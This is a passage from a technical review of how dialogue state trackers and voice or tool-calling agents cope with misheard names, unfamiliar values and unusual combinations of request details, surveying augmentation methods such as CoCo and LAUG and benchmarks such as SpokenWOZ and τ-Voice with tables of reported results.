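Errors in the carrier phrase often do little damage. "Can you tell me how much parking coast" is still obviously a question about parking. But a misheard name goes into the dialogue state as a slot value, and the database search then returns nothing or the wrong place.

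In *Keyword-Aware ASR Error Augmentation for Robust Dialogue State Tracking* (since retitled *Speak & Spell*), Lee, Im and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of recognition errors using a spoken version of MultiWOZ, a collection of tourist conversations. With the recogniser Whisper large, their tracker's joint goal accuracy was 34.9 percent and it got 52.1 percent of names right. On 50 conversations they had corrected by hand, the figures were 45.2 and 86.5 percent. Fifty conversations is a small sample, but a 34-point loss on names is unlikely to be due to chance.

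Whisper large gets only 2.7 percent of words wrong on a standard test of read-aloud books. That figure is a poor guide to how well it will recognize the names of small towns and guesthouses, which are rare and cannot be predicted from the rest of the sentence.

### Making training text look misheard

The most direct way to imitate recognition errors is to read a training utterance aloud with a speech synthesiser, run the audio through a recogniser and keep the resulting text. The dialogue state keeps the correct value, so the model learns to write "Cambridge" when the text contains something slightly different. Liu and colleagues used this method for one of the four alterations in their robustness tests.

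The errors in a round trip come from a real recogniser, but the voice is synthetic, which makes it easier to recognise than a real caller's. In *Speech Aware Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC11)* (2022), which produced the spoken MultiWOZ, one baseline's joint goal accuracy was 35.6 percent on synthetic speech, 32.3 percent when people read the same lines aloud, and 30.9 percent when they put the lines in their own words. *Is one brick enough to break the wall* (2023) reports that the competition's best entry also did worse on human speech, by 4 to 4.5 points.

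Phonetic substitution imitates recognition errors without using audio. Tian and colleagues swap letters that sound alike, such as "b" and "p", and split long words, which turns "moderately priced" into "mode rately briced". A more systematic method uses a confusion matrix, which records how often a recogniser mistakes one word for another, so that a program can make the same mistakes at the same rates. *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (2020) used this method to train models that classify what an utterance does in the conversation. The altered copies helped most when the model was small or the training data scarce.

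A large language model can also write the errors, if the prompt shows it some correct sentences next to their misheard versions.

### The DSTC10 challenge

The tenth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC10) used written training data and spoken test data. Teams could train on MultiWOZ, which is about Cambridge, but had to track the dialogue state in 783 recorded conversations about San Francisco. They also received 107 recorded conversations for validation and a database of 855 places. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Knowledge-grounded Task-oriented Dialogue Modeling on Spoken Conversations Track at DSTC10* that the speech recogniser used to transcribe the conversations had a word error rate of 26 percent.

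The organisers' baseline was TripPy, a BERT-based tracker that fills slots mostly by copying words from the conversation. Its joint goal accuracy was 54.27 percent on written MultiWOZ and 0.43 percent, or four of 936 turns, on the spoken validation data.

Speech recognition errors caused little of that drop. When Kim and colleagues gave TripPy human transcripts, its F1 on slot values rose from 43.2 to 48.6, compared with 90.8 on MultiWOZ. Removing every recognition error therefore closed only about a ninth of the gap. The rest came from the spoken style and from a new city whose names were not in TripPy's training data. Using the recogniser's ten best guesses instead of only the first didn't help significantly. Even the most accurate of the ten had a word error rate of 21.9 percent, compared with 24.1 percent for the first.

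Baidu won with TOD-DA, the system by Tian and colleagues, which was trained on data from two programs. The dialogue enrichment program replaced slot values in MultiWOZ with values from another database. It also built new conversations by drawing a likely sequence of actions, such as the user giving a detail and the system asking for another, then picking a sentence pattern for each action and filling in the gaps. The speech simulator converted the results to speech in various accents and back to text, and added the four types of disfluency and the letter-level changes. Together the programs produced 376,900 conversations, compared with about 10,000 in MultiWOZ.

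| Entry | Joint goal accuracy on the spoken test |
|---|---|
| TripPy baseline | 0.4 |
| Third-placed team | 27.7 |
| Second-placed team | 36.1 |
| TOD-DA, one model | 40.7 |
| TOD-DA, several models voting | 46.2 |

Tian and colleagues give no score for dialogue enrichment or speech simulation alone, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. Kim and colleagues point out that the winner combined three kinds of augmentation, while each of the next three teams used one. But the winner also had a model with 1.6 billion parameters that writes out the state instead of copying it, and models of that type did better across the competition. When a caller's "Latin American food" was transcribed as "lat america food", Baidu's model still wrote "Latin American", while a tracker that copies would have recorded "lat america".

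Dialogue enrichment probably helped more than speech simulation. It supplied the San Francisco names, and some of its sentence patterns came from the spoken validation conversations, which resemble the test conversations. The TripPy experiment also supports this, though recognition errors may well matter more once a model has learned the names.

### Corrupting the names on purpose

Lee and colleagues suspected that most augmentation puts its errors in the wrong places. If a program garbles "I'd like to find", the model learns nothing about misheard hotels. Their method has a language model corrupt each utterance in two passes:

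1. They ran 300 hours of public recordings through Whisper base, a small recogniser, and stored each correct transcript with its misheard version.
2. For each training utterance, a program converts the text to phonetic symbols, finds the three stored sentences that sound most like it and puts them in a prompt. The language model then writes a misheard version of the whole utterance.
3. A second prompt marks the slot values with highlighting tags and shows three handwritten examples of misheard names. The language model corrupts the marked words.
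4. The tracker trains on the original and corrupted utterances together, with the correct names in the dialogue state for both.

"I am going to auburn" became "I am flowing to auburng", and in a request for a train to Loris on Thursday, Loris became "lorri" and Thursday became "thursdae".

The next table compares this with other kinds of augmentation, using GPT-3.5 as the language model and T5, a small text model, as the tracker. Each cell gives joint goal accuracy, then the percentage of names the tracker got right. The noisy recordings have café and traffic sounds mixed in, and Whisper large transcribed them.

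| Added training data | Whisper base | Whisper large, noisy | Whisper large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 / 45.8 | 29.7 / 46.8 | 34.9 / 52.1 |
| Speech round trip | 29.9 / 46.3 | 30.0 / 47.4 | 35.1 / 52.0 |
| Back-translation through German | 31.7 / 49.2 | 31.3 / 51.0 | 36.3 / 54.8 |
| Language model, first pass only | 31.3 / 50.7 | 31.1 / 52.3 | 35.4 / 55.8 |
| Language model, both passes | 32.4 / 51.1 | 32.2 / 52.7 | 36.6 / 55.9 |

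The full method gained about 2.5 points of joint goal accuracy and 5 to 6 points on names when speech recognition was poor. The baseline varied by only about 0.3 points between training runs, which is too little to explain the gains.

The speech round trip had almost no effect. The synthesiser's clear voice left 61 percent of the names unchanged, which gave the tracker few errors to learn from. Back-translation doesn't try to imitate sound, but it changed 73 percent of the names and easily beat the round trip. Across the methods, the gain on names roughly follows how many names each one altered, and the realism of the errors seems to have mattered less.

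The marking step, the paper's main idea, helped less than one might expect. With GPT-3.5 and the small recogniser, it raised joint goal accuracy by 1.1 points and the score on names by half a point. With two open models, it raised joint goal accuracy by about 0.4 points. On noisy audio, it cut wrong values from 5,907 to 5,726, but the tracker also filled in more slots that the user hadn't mentioned, up from 1,899 to 2,000.

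Replacing the Whisper base recogniser with Whisper large raised joint goal accuracy by 5 points without any augmentation, twice the gain from the full language-model method. The two gains largely add up when both changes are made, but even then the tracker got only 56 percent of names right.

Training on text probably can't close that gap. The test conversations use names that never occur in the training data, so the tracker has to guess an unfamiliar spelling. If the text contains "lorri", it might mean Loris, Lorry or somewhere else, and only the audio or a list of real stations could show which is meant.

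Imitating spoken style alone also helps. In *Leveraging LLMs for Written to Spoken Style Data Transformation*, Gulzar, Busto and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite written conversations in a spoken style. This raised joint goal accuracy by 3.39 points, a relative gain of 11.6 percent, which implies a starting score of about 29.

### Real phone calls

SpokenWOZ uses recorded speech instead of imitating it. Si and colleagues had 250 people in several countries play tourist and clerk over the phone, and collected 5,700 conversations totalling 249 hours of audio. They corrected the clerks' side of the transcripts but left the recogniser's errors in the tourists' side.

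Callers often gave long values in pieces. One read out a licence plate as "n e", then "8 6", then "g z w" over three turns. In the ID number example, the caller first said 7525, then apologised and changed it to 7524, so the tracker had to replace one digit in the middle of a number that was still growing. Other values took some reasoning. A caller who wants a table for "me, my parents and my grandparents" needs five seats. (Si and colleagues count it that way, though some families would need seven.)

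SPACE, a tracker that reaches 57.5 percent joint goal accuracy on written MultiWOZ, scored 22.7 percent on SpokenWOZ. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because SpokenWOZ adds slots for personal details.

| Tracker | All slots | Without values split across turns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no training | 13.8 | 16.3 |
| SPACE, text only | 22.7 | 27.0 |
| SPACE plus audio | 24.1 | 27.3 |
| SPACE plus audio, matched word by word | 25.7 | 28.2 |

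Si and colleagues found that giving SPACE the audio as well as the text added 2.9 points over all slots, but only 1.2 when they left out values split across turns. The audio therefore seems to help most with split values such as phone numbers, emails and licence plates, where the recogniser may drop a digit that is still in the recording. ChatGPT often copied misheard words straight into the dialogue state.

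### Agents that take audio directly

By 2026 several companies sold models that take in the caller's voice and produce speech and function calls without a separate transcript. In principle such a model can use everything in the recording. Models working directly from audio classified spoken Bavarian requests more accurately than models working from transcripts, but choosing an intent doesn't require spelling names correctly, so the result may not extend to tasks that do.

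*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three voice models on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. A language model with a synthetic voice played the caller, and success depended mainly on whether the database ended up in the right state. GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks by text. The voice models completed 31 to 51 percent with clean audio and 26 to 38 percent with noise, varied accents and interruptions.

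Much of that gap is unrelated to speech input. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, while GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't, completed 54 percent, only slightly more than the best voice model. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar and Fu, 2026) gave each model the same tool-calling test as text and as audio, and scores were 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with audio. Most of that loss came from misheard argument values.

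On the shop tasks, Ray and colleagues added each difficulty separately. The figures are the percentage of 114 tasks completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| Noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| Varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| Interruptions and other overlapping talk | 33 | 57 | 52 |
| All of these | 30 | 45 | 39 |

xAI's model scored 18 points lower with accented speech, while Google's scored only 1 point lower. The accents came from synthetic voices, so results with real speakers might differ. xAI's model also did slightly better with interruptions than without, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little here.

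Two people then reviewed 91 failed calls on tasks that text models could do. Among calls that failed even with clean audio, faulty reasoning was slightly more common than mishearing. Agents most often got stuck confirming the caller's identity. They got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, so they could not open the account. Direct audio input therefore mostly moves these errors from the transcript to the function call.

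Agents that can listen and speak at once also have to judge whether a pause means the caller has finished. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on recordings of real people hesitating, restarting and correcting themselves. The best, GPT-Realtime, completed 60 percent of the tasks. Across all the systems, the two most consistent failures were on self-corrections and on requests that take several steps of reasoning. A traditional chain of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser always took its turn when it should, but needed about 10 seconds to respond, compared with 4 for the fastest model.

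Waiting for the caller to finish has a benefit, though. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system that often started speaking while the caller was hesitating. Ultravox, which waits for the end of the turn, beat it on some measures because it never called a function too early. If a caller says "a train to Oxford, no, Cambridge", an agent that acts after "Oxford" may book the wrong train.

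The 60 percent on this test and the 51 percent on τ-Voice measure different things. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) recommends reporting correct function calls and correct final databases separately, since one doesn't guarantee the other.

Data augmentation for these models has to produce altered audio as well as altered text. *SpokenUS* provides 1,034 hours of task-oriented speech with added disfluencies, interruptions and values split across turns, and a simulated caller built from that speech.

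### Asking the caller to spell it

Human clerks ask when a name is unclear. Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, tested whether voice agents can do the same. In each of 200 short calls, the agent had to collect a missing value, such as an email address, a date or the name of a medicine, and store it exactly. A few calls required two or three values. A text agent passed all 200, so understanding the task was not the difficulty.

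The voice agents, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, misheard 42 to 69 percent of the values on the first attempt. Each agent did every task in normal conditions, with noise, and with interruptions and restarts. When the agents could decide whether to check a value, they got it right in all three conditions for only 14 to 41 percent of tasks.

Success varied widely with the kind of value. Agents passed all three conditions for 60 percent of dates, 47 percent of phone numbers and 30 percent of people's names, but only 8 percent of email addresses and 2 percent of medicines. Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format that rules out most mishearings. Medicines come from a known list, but the agents didn't have it. Checking what they heard against such a list might help a good deal, though Ray and Barres didn't try it.

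They did try a stricter prompt, which told the agent to ask for the value, have the caller spell it or read it back, correct any mistake, get a confirmation and only then save it. This raised the share of tasks passed in all three conditions by 14 to 31 points, to between 37 and 54 percent. It added 21 to 28 seconds to each call and needed no training. It is the biggest improvement in any of these experiments, apart from TOD-DA's recovery from a baseline that barely worked. Lee and colleagues measured something different, so their 2.5 points are not directly comparable, but the difference is large.

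Agents that chose for themselves when to check a value often noticed a doubtful one but failed to fix it. Only 24 to 37 percent of the errors they checked ended up correct. Wrong values ended up correct 10 percent of the time when the agent neither asked for a spelling nor read the value back, about 25 percent when it did one of these, and 35 percent when it did both. Because the agents chose when to check, these figures don't prove that checking caused the improvement, but results with the stricter prompt suggest that it helps.

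Scripted hesitations made little difference. Self-correction, faltering while spelling and other such habits lowered success by an average of 3.6 points, with a margin of error from a 10-point loss to a 3-point gain. Lin and colleagues found self-correction much more damaging. They used recordings of real people whose requests needed several function calls, whereas the simulated caller here fixed the mistake at once and then answered every question accurately. Real callers are less patient and may not be willing to spell an email address twice.

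Errors also add up when a call needs several values. When agents had to collect three, they got 75 percent of individual values right but got all three right in only 53 percent of calls. If the errors were independent, all three would be right in 42 percent of calls (0.75³), so the errors must cluster in the same calls. Checking each value as it came in and letting the agent try again raised the share of successful multi-value calls from 64 to 82 percent. A company can run such a check only when it already has the customer's record. For a new customer's email address, the agent has to rely on reading it back.

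## New names and unusual combinations of details

A system can also fail on a correctly spelt name that was missing from its training data. If a user writes "I need a train to Harrogate" and no training conversation mentioned Harrogate, a tracker may leave the destination empty or fill in Cambridge. Adding reworded copies of the training requests would not help, because the phrasing is ordinary and only the name is new. Unusual combinations of details cause the same problem. A model that has seen many cuisines and party sizes can still fail on "Chinese, for eight" if those two details rarely appeared in one message.

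### What MultiWOZ leaves untested

*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) measured how many of the values in MultiWOZ's development and test sets also occur in its training data. For the names of hotels, restaurants and attractions, and the departure points and destinations of taxis and trains, the overlap was between 94.5 and 99.6 percent, depending on the slot. A tracker can therefore do well on the test by learning the names, even if it is poor at working out from the sentence which words are a name.

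The test set also combines details in much the same way as the training data. When a restaurant customer in the training data gives the number of diners, 78 percent of the other details in the same message are the day or time of the booking, and only 2.1 percent are the type of food. In the test set, the figures are 75 and 1.6 percent. This is probably because the written tasks had people find a restaurant first and book it afterwards. Someone texting a real restaurant service might well give all these details in one message.

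Some values are also far more common than others. Qian, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ*, found that Cambridge is the destination in about half of the train conversations, although there are 13 possible destinations. One of their measures of this imbalance is

evenness = log(1 / share of the most common value) / log(number of possible values)

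The measure equals 1 when all values are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. It is log 2 / log 13 = 0.27 for train destinations, 0.96 for the day of a restaurant booking, and only 0.05 for hotel internet. The hotel internet value is "yes" 10,023 times, "no" 326 times and "free" 9 times, so a tracker that always answered "yes" would be right 97 percent of the time.

### Names from memory

Qian and colleagues give an example of an error that a tracker can learn from such data. A user asks about a train on Wednesday but has not yet given a destination. SimpleTOD, a tracker that uses the language model GPT-2 to write out the dialogue state as text, records Wednesday correctly but also adds Cambridge as the destination.

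To measure the effect of new names, researchers replaced the names in the MultiWOZ test set with names from another dataset, so that "bridge guest house" became "best western of long beach". Joint goal accuracy fell from 56.0 to 27.0 percent for a tracker that uses BART, a language model that generates text. In one altered conversation, the system offered a room at Hotel Kings Cross and the user accepted, but the tracker recorded "a and b guest house", a name that appears nowhere in the conversation.

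One way to prevent such inventions is to have the tracker copy words from the conversation instead of generating them. Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Know Thy Strengths*, compared the two designs by scrambling the letters of names, for example turning "cambridge" into "mbadgceir". They counted a turn as correct only if the tracker got the whole state right both before and after the change.

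| Tracker | How it fills slots | Joint goal accuracy, unaltered | Right before and after scrambling | Recorded names that occur in the scrambled conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TripPy | mostly copies | 62.3 | 16.5 | 100 |
| SOLOIST | writes | 54.8 | 10.7 | 81.1 |
| BART | writes | 52.5 | 9.8 | 75.4 |

About a quarter of the names that the BART tracker recorded were not in the scrambled conversation. TripPy cannot make that mistake because it copies words from the conversation, but it can still copy the wrong ones, and it got the state right in both the original and scrambled versions for only about one turn in six. Scrambled names are also a harsher test than real ones, since customers don't use names like "Mbadgceir" and a tokenizer will break them into meaningless pieces. With paraphrased requests, the ranking reversed. Trackers that write the state were right both before and after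 paraphrasing on 43 to 45 percent of turns, compared with about 36 percent for those that copy.

*Data Augmentation for Copy-Mechanism in Dialogue State Tracking* (2020) attributes the weakness of copying to trackers mostly memorising values and making too little use of the words around them. It proposes adding copies of the training requests in which random strings replace the real values. Memorising a random string doesn't help, so the tracker has to rely on clues such as "a train to". This improved results on unseen values but slightly worsened them on familiar ones, and developers can tune this balance.

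### Making a request that the user might have made

CoCo (controllable counterfactuals) covers both new names and new combinations of details. It takes a real conversation up to some point and replaces the user's last message with another the user could plausibly have sent. Slides by Li and colleagues work through one example.

The user has asked for a restaurant in the centre, and the system asks about any preferences. In the original reply, the user wants British food and a table at 18:00. CoCo first changes the goal, which is the list of details that the reply should convey. It can drop a slot, change a value or add a slot. Here it drops the time, changes British to Chinese and adds a party of two. The new values come from a prepared list for each slot, and a separate list determines which slots may appear together. Li and colleagues made three versions of the separate list, with common,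 neutral and rare combinations.

A small language model, T5, then writes several candidates for the user's message, based on the system's last message and the details to include. It was trained for this task on MultiWOZ. Two filters check the candidates.

| Proposed message | Contains every new value? | Free of other slots? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I want to book a table at a Chinese restaurant. | no, the party size is missing | yes | rejected |
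| Sure. I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 2 people at 18:00. | yes | no, it gives a time | rejected |
| Yes, I want to book a table for 2 at a Chinese restaurant. | yes | yes | kept |

A simple text match can find missing values, but detecting extra details takes a trained classifier because the words the model might add can't be listed in advance. The model probably adds the unwanted 18:00 because it was trained on conversations in which party sizes and booking times nearly always appear together, which is the kind of imbalance CoCo is meant to correct.

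The last step is to update the label:

new state = (old state − details from the original message) + details from the new message

The old state was centre, British and 18:00. Removing the details from the original message leaves only centre, and adding the new ones gives centre, Chinese and two people. This rule can fail if the original message corrected an earlier detail. If the user first asked for Friday and then switched to Saturday, the old state contains only Saturday. If CoCo drops Saturday, the new state has no day, even though the user's earlier request for Friday still stands. Such cases are presumably uncommon.

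Salesforce's blog post about the method, *CoCo-DST*, shows that the model can also write requests for flights from New York to San Francisco, though MultiWOZ contains no flights. A developer could use the model to draft examples for a service that has no customers yet.

Value substitution is similar to CoCo but simpler, because it only swaps values inside the original sentence. Li and colleagues swap a value only if it appears in the user's message and not in the system's. For example, if the system recommended a British restaurant and the user agreed to "the British one", changing "British" to "Chinese" in the user's message would make the conversation incoherent. Liu and colleagues tested a similar swap of slot values.

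### How far the trackers fell

Li and colleagues tested TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy, three leading trackers from 2019 and 2020. TRADE can either copy a word or produce one from its vocabulary. Back-translation lowered the trackers' joint goal accuracy by at most 2 points. Substituting names that occur in MultiWOZ's test set but not in its training set lowered it by up to 11.8 points. Names from outside MultiWOZ, such as hotels taken from Wikipedia, lowered it by about 10 points more for every tracker.

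The table gives results for full CoCo and for CoCo+, the hardest version. CoCo+ uses value substitution whenever CoCo fails to produce an acceptable message, so it alters more turns.

| Tracker | Original test | CoCo | CoCo+, rare combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADE | 49.4 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| SimpleTOD | 55.8 | 31.6 | – |
| TripPy | 61.3 | 42.3 | 35.5 |

(The original score for SimpleTOD comes from its developers' paper.) TRADE lost 30.8 points on the hardest version. This understates the effect, because CoCo doesn't alter turns where the user adds no details, such as a thank-you, and TRADE's correct answers on those turns account for 13.8 points of its score. On the remaining turns, its correct answers contributed 4.8 points, down from 35.6, a loss of almost seven in eight.

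Faulty test data doesn't seem to explain the losses. Three people judged samples of 100 messages and found that the label matched the message in 96 to 99 percent of the CoCo examples, compared with 85 percent of the original human ones. They judged 82 percent of the messages with rare combinations to sound human, compared with 87 percent of the originals. Removing the filter for extra slots lowered every tracker's score by another point, which suggests roughly how much mislabelled messages can distort such a test.

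Li and colleagues also left out one operation at a time. The next table shows how many points each tracker regained.

| Operation left out | TRADE | SimpleTOD | TripPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing values | 7.9 | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Adding slots | 4.2 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Dropping slots | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Changed values hurt TRADE and SimpleTOD most, whereas TripPy had more trouble with added slots. Dropping slots shortens the messages and apparently makes them a little easier. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of new names from that of new combinations, because added slots also get their values from the list of unfamiliar values. Rarity does matter on its own, though, since every tracker did worse as the combinations became less common.

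In *Counterfactual Matters*, Huang (2021) ran a similar test on trackers that generate the dialogue state, and their joint goal accuracy fell from 50.91 to 16.27 percent.

### Why the label has to change with the text

A misspelt or reworded copy of an utterance can keep the original's label, but changing a name or combining details in a new way creates a different request, which needs its own label. Keeping the old label would train the tracker to make the mistakes that the method is meant to fix.

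If a program changes "British" to "Chinese" in the text but leaves "British" in the state label, training penalises the tracker for recording what the user asked for. After enough of these copies, the tracker will learn to pay less attention to the message and to record whatever value is usual. If the program adds a slot to the text but not to the label, the tracker learns to ignore a detail that the user gave. If it drops a slot from the text but keeps it in the label, the tracker learns to make details up, as with the missing price range in the example from Axman and colleagues.

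Misheard names need the opposite treatment from new ones. When Lee and colleagues corrupted "Loris" into "lorri", they rightly kept Loris in the label, because the caller still wanted to go there. This kind of augmentation trains a tracker to replace an unfamiliar word with a known name, while augmentation with new names trains it to record the unfamiliar word as it stands. A phone system needs to do both, but the text alone often doesn't show which is correct.

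To train an end-to-end model on altered conversations, a developer needs to change the search and the system's next reply as well as the state. If the user's request changes from British to Chinese food, the original reply no longer fits, because its restaurant came from a search for British food. CoCo avoids this by ending each altered conversation at the user's new message, which is enough for training a tracker.

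### What training on the new requests recovered

Li and colleagues added CoCo+ messages with rare combinations to the training data and retrained all three trackers. They used different new names in training and testing, so no tracker could succeed by memorising them. All three improved on every altered test. TripPy's score on the hardest test rose from 35.5 to 56.2 percent, recovering 20.7 of the 25.8 points it had lost.

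This is still matched augmentation, because the same language model wrote the training and test messages and the same list of rare combinations shaped both. TripPy may therefore have partly learned patterns in that model's writing. The result is still more convincing than most because training and testing used separate names, so the tracker must have become better at finding names from context.

TripPy also improved on the original test, from 61.3 to 62.6 percent, although augmentation often slightly lowers scores on unaltered data. The gain is probably not due to chance, since Cho and colleagues trained TripPy five times and got a standard error of only 0.2 points.

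More copies brought larger gains. These scores use TripPy's own rules for cleaning up answers before marking, which is why they start lower.

| Copies added, relative to the original training data | Joint goal accuracy on the original test |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0 |
| 1× | 56.0 |
| 2× | 56.9 |
| 4× | 59.7 |
| 8× | 60.5 |

In the 2024 comparison of eight augmentation methods, by contrast, adding four copies of each conversation hurt performance once the training set reached about 2,000 conversations. Those copies mostly reworded requests already in the training data, while each CoCo copy contains a different request. Cleaner labels may also have helped CoCo, since Li and colleagues trained their message writer on a corrected version of MultiWOZ, and its messages matched their labels more often than human-written messages did. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

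### Tool-calling agents and values they were never given

Today's agents use language models whose training text mentions most towns and many hotels, so it is hard to say which names count as unseen. Recent tests instead measure whether an agent passes the user's details accurately to a function call.

Plain copying has become reliable. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models chains of up to eight calls in which each call needed a number from the previous result. When the earlier steps were correct, the models made 389 errors. All were wrong choices of tool, and none were miscopied numbers. This was an easy test of copying, since the number had appeared only one step earlier.

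Results are similar for harder values. In *System 1 agents*, Tzanis and Klontzas (2026) tested nine open-weight models on requests to 157 biomedical tools, many of them full of technical settings and identifiers. The best model filled in 97.2 percent of the 6,056 values users had stated.

The agents were much worse at leaving out values that the user hadn't stated. Depending on the model and its settings, between 5.5 and 19.7 percent of calls contained at least one invented value, usually an option or file path. When a request lacked a value that the tool required, the most accurate model made one up 27.6 percent of the time, and the worst 62.1 percent. Letting the models reason before answering did not stop this. SimpleTOD made a similar error when it added Cambridge to a request that named no destination, although a 2026 model draws on general knowledge rather than one small dataset.

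Systems also often make up details when the user's name for something differs from the database's. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant using the model Qwen3-32B. When asked about quality problems at "the bonding station", the assistant needed the station's internal identifier and made up a plausible one. The search found no records, so the assistant reported that the station had no problems. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls, the model fabricated 43 percent of the identifiers. The tools accepted any text as an identifier, so they didn't reject false ones. A hotel chain's assistant could make the same mistake if the booking system uses codes for branches.

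Agents also misformat values. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, Skripko (2025) added a formatting rule to the description of one argument in each test function, such as a fixed number of commas or quotation marks around the text. None of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, followed the rules more than 80 percent of the time. A booking service would probably have less trouble, because Skripko removed the rules that were easy for most models, and few booking systems require a set number of commas. Booking systems do need correctly formatted dates and times, which this test hardly covers.

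*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that passing bad arguments to a tool lowered agents' task success by more than 12 percent in most cases, while choosing the wrong tool lowered it by less than 8 percent. Agents often noticed that they had chosen the wrong tool and tried another, but they tended to trust the result of a call with a wrong argument. Larger models handled empty arguments better than smaller models did, but they were hardly better at handling wrong ones.

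Tzanis and Klontzas prevent invented values by having the model choose values instead of writing them. Their program collects possible values from the request and the tool's description, and the model picks one or answers that the user didn't specify one. If a required value is missing, the program asks for it. Their best agent of this kind filled in 97.0 percent of stated values, about the same as the best ordinary agent, and none of the 10,888 calls across all six versions contained an invented value.

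The design has the same strength as a tracker that copies, and probably the same limit. If a speech recogniser gets a station's name wrong and the tool's description doesn't list the stations, the agent can only pass on the wrong name or ask the caller.

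## Four kinds of alteration tested together and on real speakers

Training and testing a model on the same kinds of altered utterance can make it look more robust than it is, and a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues can be used to estimate by how much. With their toolkit, LAUG (language understanding augmentation), they trained five models on four kinds of altered utterance and tested them on the same four kinds. They then tested two of the models on requests that people had spoken aloud. The models date from 2016 to 2020, so the scores are out of date, but few later studies have tested the same training on both synthetic and real requests.

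### One request altered four ways

LAUG alters labelled utterances from MultiWOZ (the tourist conversations) and Frames (the holiday bookings). One of the original MultiWOZ utterances is "I'm leaving from Leicester and should arrive in Cambridge by 13:45." The last two columns show how much each method changed the MultiWOZ data overall.

| Alteration | Result | Words changed | Slot values changed |
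|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | I'm leaving from Leicester and in arrive should Cambridge by 06:54 | 16.0% | 36.3% |
| Paraphrase | Departing from Leicester and going to Cambridge. I need to arrive by 13:45 | 74.4% | 13.3% |
| Speech round trip | I'm leaving from lester and should arrive in Cambridge by thirteen forty five | 14.5% | 40.8% |
| Disfluency | … should arrive in King's College, sorry, I mean Cambridge by 13:45 | 30.4% | 0.4% |

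The word edits insert, delete, swap or replace about one word in ten and leave the slot values alone. A separate step replaces some slot values and updates the label, for example changing 13:45 to 06:54. For paraphrases, the language model SC-GPT writes a new sentence from the intent and slot values, without using the original wording. The program then searches the new sentence for near matches to the original slot values and corrects any that SC-GPT has garbled.

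In the speech round trip, a synthetic voice reads the utterance aloud and a recogniser, DeepSpeech2, transcribes it. LAUG then changes the label to match the misheard text, whereas Lee and colleagues kept the correct name in the label when they corrupted names. The label in the example becomes a departure from "lester", so a model is scored as correct for copying the error, although a search for trains from "lester" may well find nothing.

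The disfluency program adds pauses, repetitions, restarts and self-corrections. It puts the pauses and repetitions at points where people tend to hesitate, which it learned from recorded phone conversations.

Annotators checked 1,000 altered utterances of each kind and judged 95 to 99 percent of them reasonable and 97 to 99 percent correctly labelled. For the speech round trip, they judged only whether the errors sounded like the original, so a clerk might not be able to work out the request from an utterance they approved.

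### What training on all four recovered

The models had to output the domain (such as trains), the intent, the slots and their values. Liu and colleagues trained each model on the original data, then trained it further on equal numbers of original and altered utterances, with a quarter of the altered ones from each method. The table gives BERT's F1 on MultiWOZ, averaged over five runs.

| Test utterances | Original training data | With altered copies | Share of the loss recovered |
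|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.40 | 93.32 | – |
| Word edits | 90.96 | 92.23 | 52% |
| Paraphrases | 88.51 | 89.45 | 19% |
| Speech round trip | 82.35 | 89.86 | 68% |
| Disfluencies | 85.98 | 92.71 | 91% |
| Average of the four | 86.95 | 91.06 | 64% |

Training on the mixture recovered nearly all of the loss from disfluencies and barely reduced performance on unaltered requests. It helped least with paraphrases. SC-GPT was trained on MultiWOZ itself, so its sentences probably stay close to the crowd workers' phrasing and add little for a model already trained on that style.

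The other models followed the same pattern. MILU and CopyNet are older networks without general language training. ToD-BERT is BERT with extra training on dialogues. The scores on altered utterances are averages over the four tests, before and after training on the mixture.

| Model | MultiWOZ, unaltered | MultiWOZ, altered | Frames, unaltered | Frames, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILU | 91.3 → 91.4 | 84.3 → 88.6 | 74.2 → 75.8 | 66.9 → 70.0 |
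| BERT | 93.4 → 93.3 | 87.0 → 91.1 | 78.8 → 78.2 | 72.8 → 75.4 |
| ToD-BERT | 93.3 → 93.3 | 87.1 → 91.3 | 80.6 → 80.4 | 74.1 → 76.5 |
| CopyNet | 91.0 → 90.5 | 80.3 → 88.6 | 67.8 → 69.4 | 60.2 → 65.4 |
| GPT-2 | 91.5 → 91.6 | 84.7 → 89.3 | 78.8 → 79.2 | 71.5 → 73.7 |

CopyNet started with the largest losses, especially on speech, where training on the mixture raised its MultiWOZ score from 71.06 to 85.69. Recovery was weaker on Frames, where BERT regained only a fifth of its loss on speech (70.31 to 72.04), compared with two thirds on MultiWOZ. Frames is a much smaller dataset, so its mixture had only about 2,100 speech copies, against about 14,400 for MultiWOZ.

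On MultiWOZ, BERT stopped improving once the training data had one altered utterance for every two originals, while GPT-2 kept improving up to four per original.

BERT's output format mattered at least as much as the extra data. In the tests above, BERT identified the domain and intent first and then labelled the slots. Without augmentation, it averaged 86.95 on the altered tests this way, but only 80.33 when it had to predict everything in one combined label per word. That 6.62-point difference is larger than the 4.11 points BERT gained from training on the altered copies.

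### Why the four kinds hardly helped each other

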